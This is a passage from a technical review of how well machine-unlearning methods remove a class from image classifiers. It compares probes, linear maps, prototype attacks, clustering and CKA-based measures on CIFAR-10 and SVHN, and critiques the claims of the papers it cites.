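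The review also recommends drawing the dots in random order and making them partly transparent. Otherwise, the dots drawn last cover the others, and a forgotten class can seem to vanish under nine retained ones. It also recommends that the caption give the perplexity, the software version and the share of each image's nearest neighbours that the plot preserves. Across the review's four datasets, t-SNE preserved the most neighbours, while PCA and a related method best preserved distances overall.

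The most useful addition is a set of measurements from the original embedding space, made on test images as well as on the images used for unlearning:

- the cosine between each embedding and the target, for forgotten and retained images separately (or the distance, if the target is the origin)
- the average cosine between two forgotten images, and between a forgotten and a retained one
- the distance from the forgotten class's mean to the nearest retained mean, compared with the spread of both classes
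- the share of each forgotten image's nearest neighbours that are also forgotten images.

The cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the target can show, without a plot, that the forgotten class is still identifiable. Suppose every forgotten image has a cosine above 0.8 with the target and every retained image has one below 0.3. The method has moved the class as intended, but anyone who knows the target can pick out the forgotten images with a threshold of 0.5. If the two ranges overlap, the class may still be identifiable from other directions, so a probe trained on all the coordinates is a better test.

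## How much of the class can be read back from the features?

Researchers can recover a forgotten class from a model's embeddings in several ways, which differ mainly in what the tester needs. Some tests require thousands of labelled images or a copy of the original model, while one requires only the unlearned model and random numbers.

### Labelled images: probes and refitted heads

A linear probe is simply a new head for the frozen encoder. Jung and colleagues refit the head without a training loop, by finding the matrix W that minimises

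Σ ‖W·z − e‖²,

where z is an image's embedding and e is a list of zeros with a 1 at the correct class.

The fitting images must include the forgotten class. Otherwise, nothing in the fit raises that class's score, and the new head will almost never predict it. The tester should also measure accuracy on images that weren't used for fitting. A linear classifier on 512 numbers can fit any labels for 513 images, barring special coincidences in their positions, so a perfect score on one person's fifty photographs means nothing if those photographs were used for fitting.

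Gao and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. They also tried a simpler readout, which gives each image the label of the nearest class mean. The table shows ResNet-18 accuracy on the single forgotten class. SalUn uses random relabelling but updates only the weights that most affect the forget set. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. SCRUB trains the model to give different outputs from the original model on the forget set only.

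| Model | CIFAR-10, own head | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest mean | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Random relabelling | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% | 87.2% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
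| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% | 67.2% | 41.4% |

Other studies that refit the head found similar recoveries. *FG-OrIU* (2026) retrained the head on all classes and recovered 15–70% of the original performance for earlier methods that forget classes one after another. *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) also reports a significant recovery after training a new head on a frozen encoder.

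#### The mismatch between features and head

Gao and colleagues trace the gap between the model's own head and the probe to the rotation described at the start, in which the forgotten class's weight vector turns away from the class's embeddings. They subtracted the overall average from the class mean, scaled the result and the weight vector to length one, and measured the distance between them. This distance is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. Unlearning increased it for the forgotten class and left it nearly unchanged for the others. When they followed random relabelling step by step on aeroplanes, the head's accuracy dropped to almost zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy stayed high for the whole run.

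If forgetting happens mostly in the head, then fixing the head should make forgetting much harder. Gao and colleagues tested this by setting each class's weight vector equal to its current mean embedding, so that the vector could no longer rotate away from the class's embeddings. Random relabelling then left accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class at 80.7%. The best result came from UNSIR, a method that damages the model with noise designed to maximise its error on the class and then repairs it on retain data. With the fixed head, the model classified 12.9% of the forgotten class correctly and a probe 31.2%, while accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%.

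They also state that methods with this head consistently beat the retrained model on the probe test. Their table doesn't support this for CIFAR-10, where random relabelling (85.7%) and SalUn (84.7%) still scored worse than the retrained model (77.4%).

#### Learning the class afresh

A probe may learn the forgotten class from scratch, as it did on the retrained networks of Cai and colleagues. In the CIFAR-100 results above, a probe recovered 85.2% of a class that the network had never seen, more than from any unlearned model. The 79.0% after random relabelling is therefore not evidence that any of the class survived. On CIFAR-10, however, the probe scored 15 points higher after random relabelling than on the retrained model, and that difference needs explaining.

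Oddly, the retrained CIFAR-100 model also scores higher than the original, at 75.0%. One possible reason is that training packs the images of the 99 known classes tightly together, so the probe can assign most of the remaining space to the new class. The probe was 74.1% accurate on the known classes, two points below the model's own head, which would be expected if some of those classes' test images fell into that space.

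The nearest-mean readout is cruder than a probe, but it can be a better test of what the model learned from the forgotten class. It has less room to learn because it can't choose which directions to use, so it works only if the images already cluster around a mean of their own. On CIFAR-10 it recovered 47.1% from the retrained model, so the excess for SalUn grows from 15 points with a probe to 47 with the nearest-mean readout.

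### The original model: a map back to the old features

A tester who has the original model doesn't need labels. In the test by Jung and colleagues, the tester runs the same images through both models and finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖z_old − W·z_new‖².

This took about six seconds. The original head then classifies the mapped embeddings W·z_new. Since a linear head applied after a linear map is itself a linear head, this test can't recover anything that the best linear probe would miss. But a high score shows that the parts of the old embedding the head relied on are still there, in linearly rearranged form.

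#### Which images the map was fitted on

The two versions of the paper describe the fitting data differently. In the first version, from July 2025, the images come from a validation set separate from the forget, retain and test sets. The authors don't say which classes the validation set contains, but it must have included the forgotten ones, because heads they refitted on it, using its labels, recognised those classes.

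The August 2026 version claims more. Its abstract describes a map fitted "with no access to the forgotten data", and its introduction describes a calibration set "disjoint from the forget-set". That wording excludes the training images the model had to forget, but not other images of the same classes. If the map was fitted only on retained classes and still recovered the forgotten ones, unlearning would have distorted all the embeddings in the same way. If the fitting included images of the forgotten classes, the old embeddings served as very detailed labels for them, and the test is close to an ordinary probe.

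#### Results

According to the 2026 version by Jung and colleagues, the map restored accuracy on the forgotten classes to within 5–15% of the original for 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. One-point contraction, which trains the scores of forget images toward zero, was the only method to withstand it. The first version gives detailed results for three forgotten classes. These are for test images, with the range over the 11 older methods in its tables:

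| Model | CIFAR-10, linear map | CIFAR-10, refitted head | SVHN, linear map | SVHN, refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Older methods | 81.7–94.5% | 82.4–94.6% | 90.9–94.1% | 90.8–94.8% |
| Retrained | 70.4% | 72.4% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| One-point contraction | 44.2% | 31.6% | 50.6% | 45.5% |

On SVHN, the map recovered 88.4% from a model never trained on the three digits, so most of the recovery there is weak evidence about unlearning. On CIFAR-10, recovery is 11 to 24 points higher for the older methods than for the retrained model.

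One-point contraction clearly does best, but its numbers need checking. Its recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10 is near 30% in the text of the first version, where it is described as chance level. The paper's table shows about 45% for the linear map, and chance among ten classes would be 10%.

The refitted head seems able to separate the three forgotten classes from the rest, but not from one another. It was right on 33.333% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 training images, as it would be if it gave them all the same one of the three labels. SVHN provides a check because its classes differ in size. Ones make up 47.2% of its training images of zeros, ones and twos, and the refitted head was right on 47.2% of those images, as it would be if it labelled them all as ones.

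So the contraction appears to have merged the three classes with each other but not with the rest, as in the earlier example of three classes sent to one point. The refitted head still classified 91.2% of the retained CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it wasn't assigning the forgotten label at random. If the model had forgotten only one class, a head that gives the whole merged group one label would have recovered that class almost completely, so the choice of three classes makes the method look stronger than it is.

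The merger is also incomplete, since the linear map's 44.2% is more than any single label could achieve. When Jung and colleagues had a transformer forget 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, the map scored 27.6% after one-point contraction, while giving every image the same label would score 5%. The map's score was still far below the 85.8% for the original model and 70.6% for the retrained model.

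### The original model: putting the old features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, also use the original model, but they ask whether the later layers of the unlearned model can still use the old features. They work with a vision transformer that was trained on a very large image collection and then adapted to ten classes. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary and can turn the features back into an activation. The test has four steps:

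1. At one layer, find the features whose activity best predicts the forgotten class (20 of them for CIFAR-10).
2. Run an image of that class through both models and read off these features.
3. In the unlearned model, replace each value h_new by h_new + 10·(h_old − h_new).
4. Let the remaining layers of the unlearned model finish the prediction.

The original model relies on the chosen features to recognize birds, the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. Removing them cut its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

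A multiplier of 1 in step 3 would copy the original model's value. With a multiplier of 10, a feature that is 0.2 in the unlearned model and 1.0 in the original becomes 8.2. The test therefore takes information about the class from the original model and amplifies it well beyond anything that model produced. A high score shows that the later layers still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model produces such a signal by itself.

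The retrained model's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining leaves the features from the original large collection in place, which is very likely. But this model started from the general-purpose weights and was given no images labelled as birds during retraining, so its head could not have learned what birds look like. Perhaps the amplified features push the embedding so far from the nine known classes that the unused tenth output has the highest score.

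Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Three methods in the study had low restored accuracy, and the first version of Jung and colleagues' paper tested the same three with its linear map. The networks and the number of forgotten classes differ (one class here, three there), but the contrast is large:

| Method | Accuracy after putting features back (layer 10) | Accuracy after linear map |
|---|---|---|
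| Retrained | 99.4% | 70.4% |
| Random relabelling | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| SalUn | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| CF-K | 27.2% | 93.0% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.0% | 93.1% |
| EU-K | 0.0% | 90.1% |

EU-K retrains the last few layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Jang and colleagues count it as effective deletion, which they define as removing the class from every layer. EU-K can't meet that definition, because the earlier layers still respond to birds exactly as before. The new layers were just never trained to classify those responses as "bird". With CF-K, which continues training the last layers instead of restarting them, putting features back at layer 8 reduced accuracy from 12.2% to 0.1%, possibly because the tenfold push disrupted the network.

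### A few images: prototypes

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, need only five labelled images of the forgotten class and control of the head. They average the five embeddings into a prototype p, scale it to length one, and blend it into the class's weight vector:

w_new = α·p + (1 − α)·w.

α is chosen so that accuracy on the retained classes falls by at most one point, which would make the change hard to notice. The attack requires no training and can work with even a single image. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on a few images of the forgotten class mostly failed to bring the class back, so resistance to fine-tuning doesn't imply resistance to this attack.

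Five images are enough because a tight class hardly needs averaging. If any two of its embeddings have cosine c, a new image has a cosine of

c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

with the average of k others. For c = 0.6 this is 0.73 with five images and can never exceed 0.77.

The results below are for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, with accuracy measured on its training images.

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class after the attack |
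|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7% |
| *Boundary Unlearning*, shadow class | 100.0% |
| SalUn | 95.3% |
| DELETE | 83.8% |
| Random relabelling | 64.1% |
| NegGrad | 2.5% |
| Spotter, weak dispersion | 62.1% |
| Spotter, strong dispersion | 0.2% |

As expected, the shadow-class method left the forget images together, and the attack completely undid the unlearning. NegGrad resisted the attack but lowered accuracy on retained test images from 94.0% to 81.4%.

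Habbati and colleagues ran the same kind of test with ten forgotten classes. They compared SalUn with two variants, one that updated a random half of the weights and one that updated all of them. On CIFAR-10, all three left the class about 52 points more recoverable than the retrained model did. On CIFAR-100, all three were close to the retrained model, which itself left much of the class recoverable. As with probes, how well a method appears to work can depend on the dataset.

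Ha and colleagues propose a defence called Spotter, which adds the average cosine between forget images to the loss. This spreads the images out so that no five of them represent the rest. When the term was weighted heavily enough, the attack recovered almost nothing, and accuracy on retained test images was still 94.0%. Adding the term to SalUn reduced recovery from 95.3% to 0.3%, though a plot still showed a small cluster of forgotten images. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who happened to draw from that cluster could partly rebuild the class.

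The formula above also implies that averaging more images helps more when the class is spread out. With c = 0.09, roughly what Zakharov's dispersion loss achieved for faces, a new image has a cosine of 0.17 with the average of five others, and up to 0.30 with the average of many.

### No labels: clustering

A tester with unlabelled images can look for groups among their embeddings. Le and colleagues built this kind of test for *DECAF*, the method that spreads predictions for forgotten images over many classes. They cluster the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 model into nine groups and then into ten. If ten groups fit better, the forgotten class presumably still has its own cluster. They measure fit with the silhouette score, the Calinski–Harabasz index (higher is better) and the Davies–Bouldin index (lower is better).

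| Model | Silhouette, 9 → 10 groups | Change in Calinski–Harabasz | Change in Davies–Bouldin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.106 → 0.102 | −88.1 | +0.091 | Safe |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.178 → 0.179 | −59.0 | +0.038 | Not safe |
| Gradient ascent | 0.052 → 0.049 | −68.8 | −0.024 | Not safe |
| *DECAF* | 0.185 → 0.183 | −57.3 | +0.018 | Safe |

The verdicts match a rule under which a model is safe only if all three measures get worse with ten groups. By that rule, further training fails because its silhouette score rose by 0.001, and *DECAF* passes because its score fell by 0.002. Differences this small could easily change with another training run or a different starting point for the clustering algorithm, so the verdicts are weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

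Le and colleagues' description of the data is also puzzling. They write that they cluster the features of the forget set, but this set holds a single class, and splitting one class into nine or ten groups wouldn't show whether it is separate from the others. The comparison makes sense only if the clustering covers all ten classes. Even then, it doesn't check whether the tenth group consists of forgotten images.

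*Revisiting Machine Unlearning* (2025) measures that directly. It clusters the whole dataset into as many groups as there are classes, then calculates how much the group reveals about whether an image is in the forget set:

I(K; X) / min(H(K), H(X)).

Here K is the group, X is membership in the forget set, I is mutual information and H is entropy. The score is 1 if the forgotten class has a group to itself and 0 if its images are spread evenly over all the groups. If all the forgotten automobiles in CIFAR-10 joined an equally large group of trucks, the score would be about 0.57, because knowing that an image is in that group would still raise the probability that it is a forgotten automobile from one in ten to one in two. The algorithm forms the groups without labels, which the tester uses only to score the result.

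### No real images: random inputs to the head

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, use no images at all. Their tester has the unlearned model and knows which of its outputs belonged to the forgotten class. The procedure is:

1. Draw random vectors of the same size as an embedding and pass them through the head.
2. For each retained class, collect many vectors that the head assigns to it.
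3. Keep the most confident ones with their assigned label, and relabel an equal number of the least confident ones as the forgotten class.
4. Freeze the encoder and train the head on this artificial set.

Real images come in only at the end, to measure the new head's accuracy.

Training on random vectors can teach the head about a real class, such as dogs, because of how each step changes the head's weights. A step on a vector s with the forgotten label adds a multiple of s to that class's weight vector and subtracts multiples of s from the others. For a real embedding z, this raises the forgotten class's score relative to the other classes' scores if s·z is positive. Dehghani and colleagues prove that the expected change in relative score is positive if the mean relabelled vector is aligned enough with the mean real embedding of the forgotten class to outweigh an error term. The random vectors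 don't otherwise have to resemble real embeddings. The result covers only the relabelled vectors' contribution to one step, so it doesn't guarantee that the full procedure succeeds.

Picking the vectors classified with the least confidence helps because the unlearned models also tend to make low-confidence predictions on real images of the forgotten class. In effect, the procedure trains the head to predict the forgotten class wherever its confidence was previously low.

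Some unlearning methods resisted the procedure. But it recovered much of the forgotten class from models unlearned with several other methods, across three datasets and three types of network. For some of these methods, it recovered more than it did from a retrained model.

Dehghani and colleagues argue that recovering the class without real examples is better evidence than a probe, because the head has not been trained on real images of the class. This is true, but a head that predicts "forgotten class" whenever it is uncertain may do so for any unfamiliar image. A model retrained without the class is also uncertain about images of it, so they report how far each score exceeds that model's score.

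One-point contraction could be vulnerable to this procedure, although this is a prediction from the method's design rather than an experimental result. Half of the artificial set carries the forgotten label, so training tends to raise that output's constant. For an embedding near the origin, the weight vectors contribute almost nothing to the outputs, so the constants determine the predicted class.

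### Nonlinear readouts and earlier layers

A low score shows only that one kind of readout failed. Suppose a class has been dispersed until its prototype is useless. Its embeddings have length one and point in random directions, while each retained class still forms a tight group. A linear head like the one in the four-class example can still identify the forgotten class, using the retained means as weight vectors and only a constant score of 0.5 for the forgotten class. A retained image scores about 0.9 for its own class, while a dispersed image scores close to zero for every retained class, so the constant is its highest score. A probe trained on enough labelled images could find this head. Spotter's score of 0.2% against prototypes would not rule out such a recovery unless the dispersed images also overlap with the retained groups.

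In other arrangements, no linear classifier does much better than chance. For example, the retained and forgotten images might form two round clouds with the same centre in 512 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.9 in each direction. The best linear classifier is then right about 51% of the time. But distances from the centre cluster around 22.6 for retained images and 20.4 for forgotten ones, so a classifier that only checks whether the distance is above 21.5 is right about 95% of the time. This case is relevant to any method that shortens embeddings.

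The class may also be easier to read from layers before the final embedding. *Erase at the Core* (2026) notes that most methods mainly change the final classifier and leave the intermediate layers very similar to the original model's. Hatami and colleagues also found that existing methods preserve the forgotten class's structure in deep layers. Changing earlier layers isn't enough by itself. When Habbati and colleagues trained only those layers, a linear classifier could still separate the forgotten class.

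A tester can respond with a more flexible probe, or with one at every layer, but both make it easier for the probe to learn the class from scratch. A large enough probe attached to the first layer is effectively a new network trained on the forgotten images, and it would succeed on any model, even one with random weights. The useful figure is therefore the difference between the results for the unlearned model and a retrained one, using the same probe, layer and labelled images.

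## Should a forgotten class look as it does in a model that never saw it?

An unlearned model can be compared with a retrained one by its embeddings as well as its probe scores. Several groups check whether the two models arrange images the same way. Others reject retraining as the standard because they want to remove more than retraining would.

### Comparing embeddings across models

Two separately trained networks use their coordinates differently, so the first number in one model's embedding of an image has no particular relation to the first number in the other's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing how each model relates the images to one another:

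1. Pass the same images through both models and subtract each model's average embedding. The results form two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image.
2. Calculate XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each is a table of the dot products between every pair of images in one model.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine between the two.

As a formula,

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two tables are the same apart from scale. Rotating all of a model's embeddings doesn't change any dot product, and rescaling them cancels out. If an embedding were a single number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two models' numbers.

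CKA computed on forget images alone cannot detect a shift of the whole class, which matters for methods that unlearn a class by moving it. Step 1 subtracts the class's average embedding, which removes its position, so the score depends only on how images of the class differ from one another. If unlearning moved the whole class to a distant target without rearranging it, forget-set CKA with the original model would still be exactly 1.

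Yong and colleagues give an example of this in a proof. They add the same vector to the embedding of every forget image in a retrained model, choosing a vector that the head ignores. The predictions don't change, but a linear readout can detect the shift. Forget-set CKA between the two models is 1, so it would not detect the difference.

### One score, two references

Le and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in the representation unlearning score (RUS):

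RUS = 2·Φ·R / (Φ + R).

RUS is the harmonic mean of R and Φ, so it is low if either is low. R is the CKA between the unlearned model and a reference model on the retain set. Φ measures forgetting, and is the forget-set CKA if the reference is a retrained model, or 1 minus the forget-set CKA if the reference is the original model.

On the forget set, one version of the score rises as the embeddings become more similar to the retrained model's, while the other rises as they become less similar to the original model's. Le and colleagues offer the second version as a practical substitute when no retrained model is available. But it keeps rising until the forget embeddings bear no relation to the original ones, which is a bigger change than retraining produces.

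These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 that forgot one CIFAR-10 class:

| Model | RUS against the original | RUS against a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| POUR-D | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Random relabelling | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.29 |

Compared with the original model, POUR-D scores slightly higher than retraining, and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, is not far behind. Compared with a retrained model, gradient ascent and random relabelling score worse than leaving the model alone. Le and colleagues write that the two versions of the score show a similar trend. POUR-D is the best of the methods that use only the forget set in both versions, but whether some of the others appear to have achieved anything depends on which version is used.

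PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, is an extreme case because Le and colleagues retrained only the head. The retrained model therefore had the same encoder as the original, and its RUS against the original would be zero. POUR-D scored 0.63, the highest of all the methods.

The retrained model scores 1.00 because it is compared with itself. *AI Engram* (2026), which also judges unlearning by CKA, reports that even models retrained with different random seeds score below 1 against each other. A fair test must therefore account for how much retrained models normally differ.

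### Ten retrained models

Yong and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes as the forgotten class. They trained ten models without aeroplanes, each with a different random seed, and kept another retrained model aside as a control. The scores of the 45 pairs among the ten models give a normal range. For forget-set CKA, this range was 0.777 to 0.836.

The range could depend on which ten models they trained, so they checked it by bootstrapping. They drew ten models at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recalculated the range, and repeated this 10,000 times, counting how often each tested model fell outside. A model that falls outside at least 95% of the time counts as inconsistent with retraining. If it falls outside 5% of the time or less, the test has found no difference, and anything in between is inconclusive. Yong and colleagues stress that falling inside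 the range doesn't certify forgetting.

They also compared the direction of movement. For each set of images, they calculated the shift in the average embedding from the original model to the unlearned one, then the cosine between that shift and the shift from the original to a retrained model.

The table adds probe results. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and Amnesiac is a form of random relabelling.

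| Model | Forget accuracy, own head | Forget accuracy, probe | Forget-set CKA | Retain-set CKA | Direction, forget set | Direction, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
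| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.703 | 0.144 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.064 |

Every unlearning method's forget-set CKA was inconsistent with retraining. Both versions of POUR, which deletes the class's direction from the embeddings, moved it less than a quarter of the way from the original model's 0.580 to the retrained model's 0.800. SCRUB's value was farther from the retrained model's than the original model's was. The control stayed within the normal range on every measure except the forget-set direction, where the result was inconclusive.

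The probes also recovered far more of the class after SSD, Amnesiac and both versions of POUR than after retraining.

The measures disagree sharply on SCRUB. Its probe score is within a point of the retrained model's, and in a t-SNE plot it looked closest to retraining of all the methods. But its CKA is far outside the normal range, and so is its effect on the other nine classes. SCRUB moved the average retain embedding 4.6 times as far as one retrained model did, and partly in the opposite direction. Testing only on aeroplanes would not reveal this effect on the other classes.

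#### How much the directions mean

The high cosines for the forget set are weaker evidence than they seem. Both shifts start from the original model's average aeroplane embedding, and this alone makes them similar. Suppose that embedding has length 1, the retrained and unlearned averages each have length 0.5, and all three are perpendicular. The cosine between the shifts is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, even though the cosine between the two end points is 0. Most of the agreement may come from both shifts moving away from the same starting point.

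The CIFAR-10 models in this study also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. This probably made the retrained models more alike than random starting weights would have, and so narrowed the normal range. Starting from these weights may also be why the directions can be compared at all, since this cosine, unlike CKA, is affected by rotations.

#### Where the mismatch lies

Yong and colleagues then split the forget embeddings into two parts, one along the direction in which retraining moves the class and one perpendicular to it, and calculated CKA for each. A single direction can give a low score by chance, so they repeated this with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions between pairs of retrained models.

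For both versions of POUR, CKA with the retrained model was unusually low along the retraining direction and unusually high across it, so the remaining mismatch was concentrated where retraining makes its main change. But the original model showed the same pattern before any unlearning, so POUR may have left much of the original arrangement in place. The evidence for this pattern is weaker for SSD and SCRUB. UNSIR and Amnesiac differed from the retrained model in all directions, with CKA below 0.1 both along the retraining direction and across it.

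The result also depends on the similarity measure and the layer. In the first three of the network's four stages, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, and clear differences appeared only right before the head. With SVCCA, an older similarity score, the control scored lower and the unlearned models looked closer to it. Yong and colleagues prefer CKA because it more reliably identifies models that differ only in their random seed.

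#### Five images of aeroplanes

To see whether the mismatch has practical consequences, Yong and colleagues trained the models on five aeroplane images and counted the passes needed to recognise 90% of aeroplane test images:

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
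| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Training on aeroplanes alone pushes a model toward calling everything an aeroplane. SCRUB reached 90% this way, since it no longer classified any other image correctly, so its speed is weak evidence of what it remembered. SSD and POUR-D provide better evidence because they relearned the class sooner than the retrained models and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, though this comes from only five successful runs between them.

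Amnesiac doesn't fit the pattern. Its embeddings of the forgotten class were among the least like a retrained model's, and a probe recovered three quarters of the aeroplanes, but the model never relearned the class in the training allowed. Differing from a retrained model can therefore make a class either easier or harder to relearn.

The mismatch also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a larger ResNet and with a small vision transformer. Each of those experiments used only one retrained model, so there is no range of normal variation between retrained models to compare the mismatch with.

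### What a model does with a class it never saw

In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, the source of the clustering score in the last section, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) looked at how a class's embeddings change when a network learns it rather than forgets it. They trained a network on nine CIFAR-10 classes and plotted its embeddings of images from the tenth. These were scattered among the known classes, mostly near the ones they resembled. After the network had also trained on the tenth class, they moved away from the other classes and formed a cluster.

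To measure this without a plot, they calculate dimensional alignment:

DA = ‖F Fᵀ U Uᵀ‖ / ‖F Fᵀ‖.

The columns of F are the forget embeddings, and the columns of U are the main directions of the retain embeddings. Multiplying F by UUᵀ keeps only the part of each forget embedding that lies along those main directions. If all the forget embeddings pointed the same way, DA would be the cosine of the angle between them and the subspace spanned by the columns of U.

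| Dataset | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.73 |

In the simple case of a single direction, the CIFAR-10 figures would correspond to angles of 70 and 38 degrees. A retrained model therefore represents an unseen class largely with features it learned from the other classes.

A class can still be identifiable in a model that never saw it. A probe recovered 65.4% of the unseen CIFAR-10 class from a retrained ResNet-18, because images can lie within the space of the retained classes but in the gaps between them, as the forgotten mean did in the four-class example. For the same architecture and dataset, Yong and colleagues report 45.1% and Gao and colleagues report 77.4%. The three studies used different forgotten classes and trained their models and probes differently, so a retrained model's score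 from another paper is a poor baseline.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, describe a different kind of separation. They reconstructed each embedding from the main directions of the retain set alone and measured the error. In the original model, the errors were similar for forget and retain images, but in the retrained model they were much larger for forget images. The variation in the forget embeddings was also concentrated in fewer directions, presumably because nothing in training led the network to develop directions for that class. Fang and colleagues call this separability but point out that it doesn't mean a linear classifier can separate the groups.

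This seems to contradict Seo and colleagues' finding that retraining brings the class closer to the retained directions, but the disagreement may not be real, because the two studies use different measures and networks. Dimensional alignment is a proportion, while the reconstruction error is an absolute distance, which Fang and colleagues calculate after subtracting an average. If that average is the class's own, subtracting it removes the offset that sets the whole class apart in the original model and leaves only variation within the class. Neither study tests whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

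Both patterns depend on removing a whole class. When the forget set was a random selection of images, Fang and colleagues found much weaker separation. Yu and colleagues found none with a probe, whose accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for every model, including the retrained one.

These results suggest that a method meant to imitate retraining should not move the class to a target perpendicular to all the retained classes, because that would give a dimensional alignment near zero, even lower than in the original model. Random directions and the target frame of Öztürk and colleagues are both nearly perpendicular in this way. Seo and colleagues instead train the model to raise the alignment, so it is unsurprising that their method reached 0.79, the same as retraining. The probe and the clustering score are more independent checks, and the method came close to retraining on both. Probe accuracy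 was 66.4%, compared with 65.4% after retraining, and the clustering score was 0.31 in both cases.

### Going past the retrained model

One-point contraction overshoots retraining. In the first version of their paper, Jung and colleagues measured CKA with the original model after a ResNet-18 had forgotten three CIFAR-10 classes:

| Model | Forget-set CKA with the original | Retain-set CKA with the original |
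|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 12 older methods | 0.62–0.90 | 0.79–0.96 |
| One-point contraction | 0.10 | 0.89 |

All the older methods left the forget embeddings more similar to the original model's than retraining did, while one-point contraction left them much less similar. One-point contraction's similarity score differs from retraining's by 0.44, compared with at most 0.36 for the older methods. Putting these scores into the RUS formula, with the original model as the reference, gives 0.89 for one-point contraction and 0.58 for retraining.

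Jung and colleagues regard the low CKA as "direct evidence of deep feature forgetting". It does show that the arrangement of the forget images changed in some way other than shrinking, because CKA doesn't depend on scale. But the measurement doesn't include the retained images, so it can't show whether the forgotten group is separate from them. The refitted heads in the last section suggest that the group is separate, and that one-point contraction mainly merged the three classes with each other.

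A result of 0.10 is better than 0.54 if the aim is to disable the classes, though it doesn't prove success. It is worse if the aim is a model that looks as if it never saw them, and anyone with the original model could measure the difference.

#### Why retraining might be the right standard

Retraining without the forget set removes what a model learned only from that set and keeps what it would have known anyway. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, measure this difference with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained with an image labels it correctly minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If an image's score is near zero, there is almost nothing to remove, and the right response to a deletion request is to leave the model nearly unchanged.

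The SVHN experiment described earlier, where the forget set was a random tenth of the images, shows how different the two standards can be. The original model labelled 99.2% of these images correctly and a retrained model 92.9%, so training on them raised accuracy by about six points, whereas one-point contraction lowered it by 92 points.

This excess can expose the deleted images. After one-point contraction, the model was wrong about 92.5% of them but only 7.4% of new test images. Someone with an image and its correct label could guess that it had been deleted whenever the model got it wrong. With equal numbers of deleted and new images, the guess would be right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-10 the contraction was much milder, and the same guess would be right 53% of the time. The privacy score that Jung and colleagues report for SVHN hardly reflects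 the problem. It was 0.607 after one-point contraction and 0.583 after retraining, a difference they don't consider significant.

When a model has forgotten a whole class, the predictions of its own classification head don't reveal this, because a model retrained without the class never predicts it either. The embeddings do reveal it. This hardly matters for aeroplanes, but a person who asked a face-recognition service to forget them may not want their photographs to show that they made the request.

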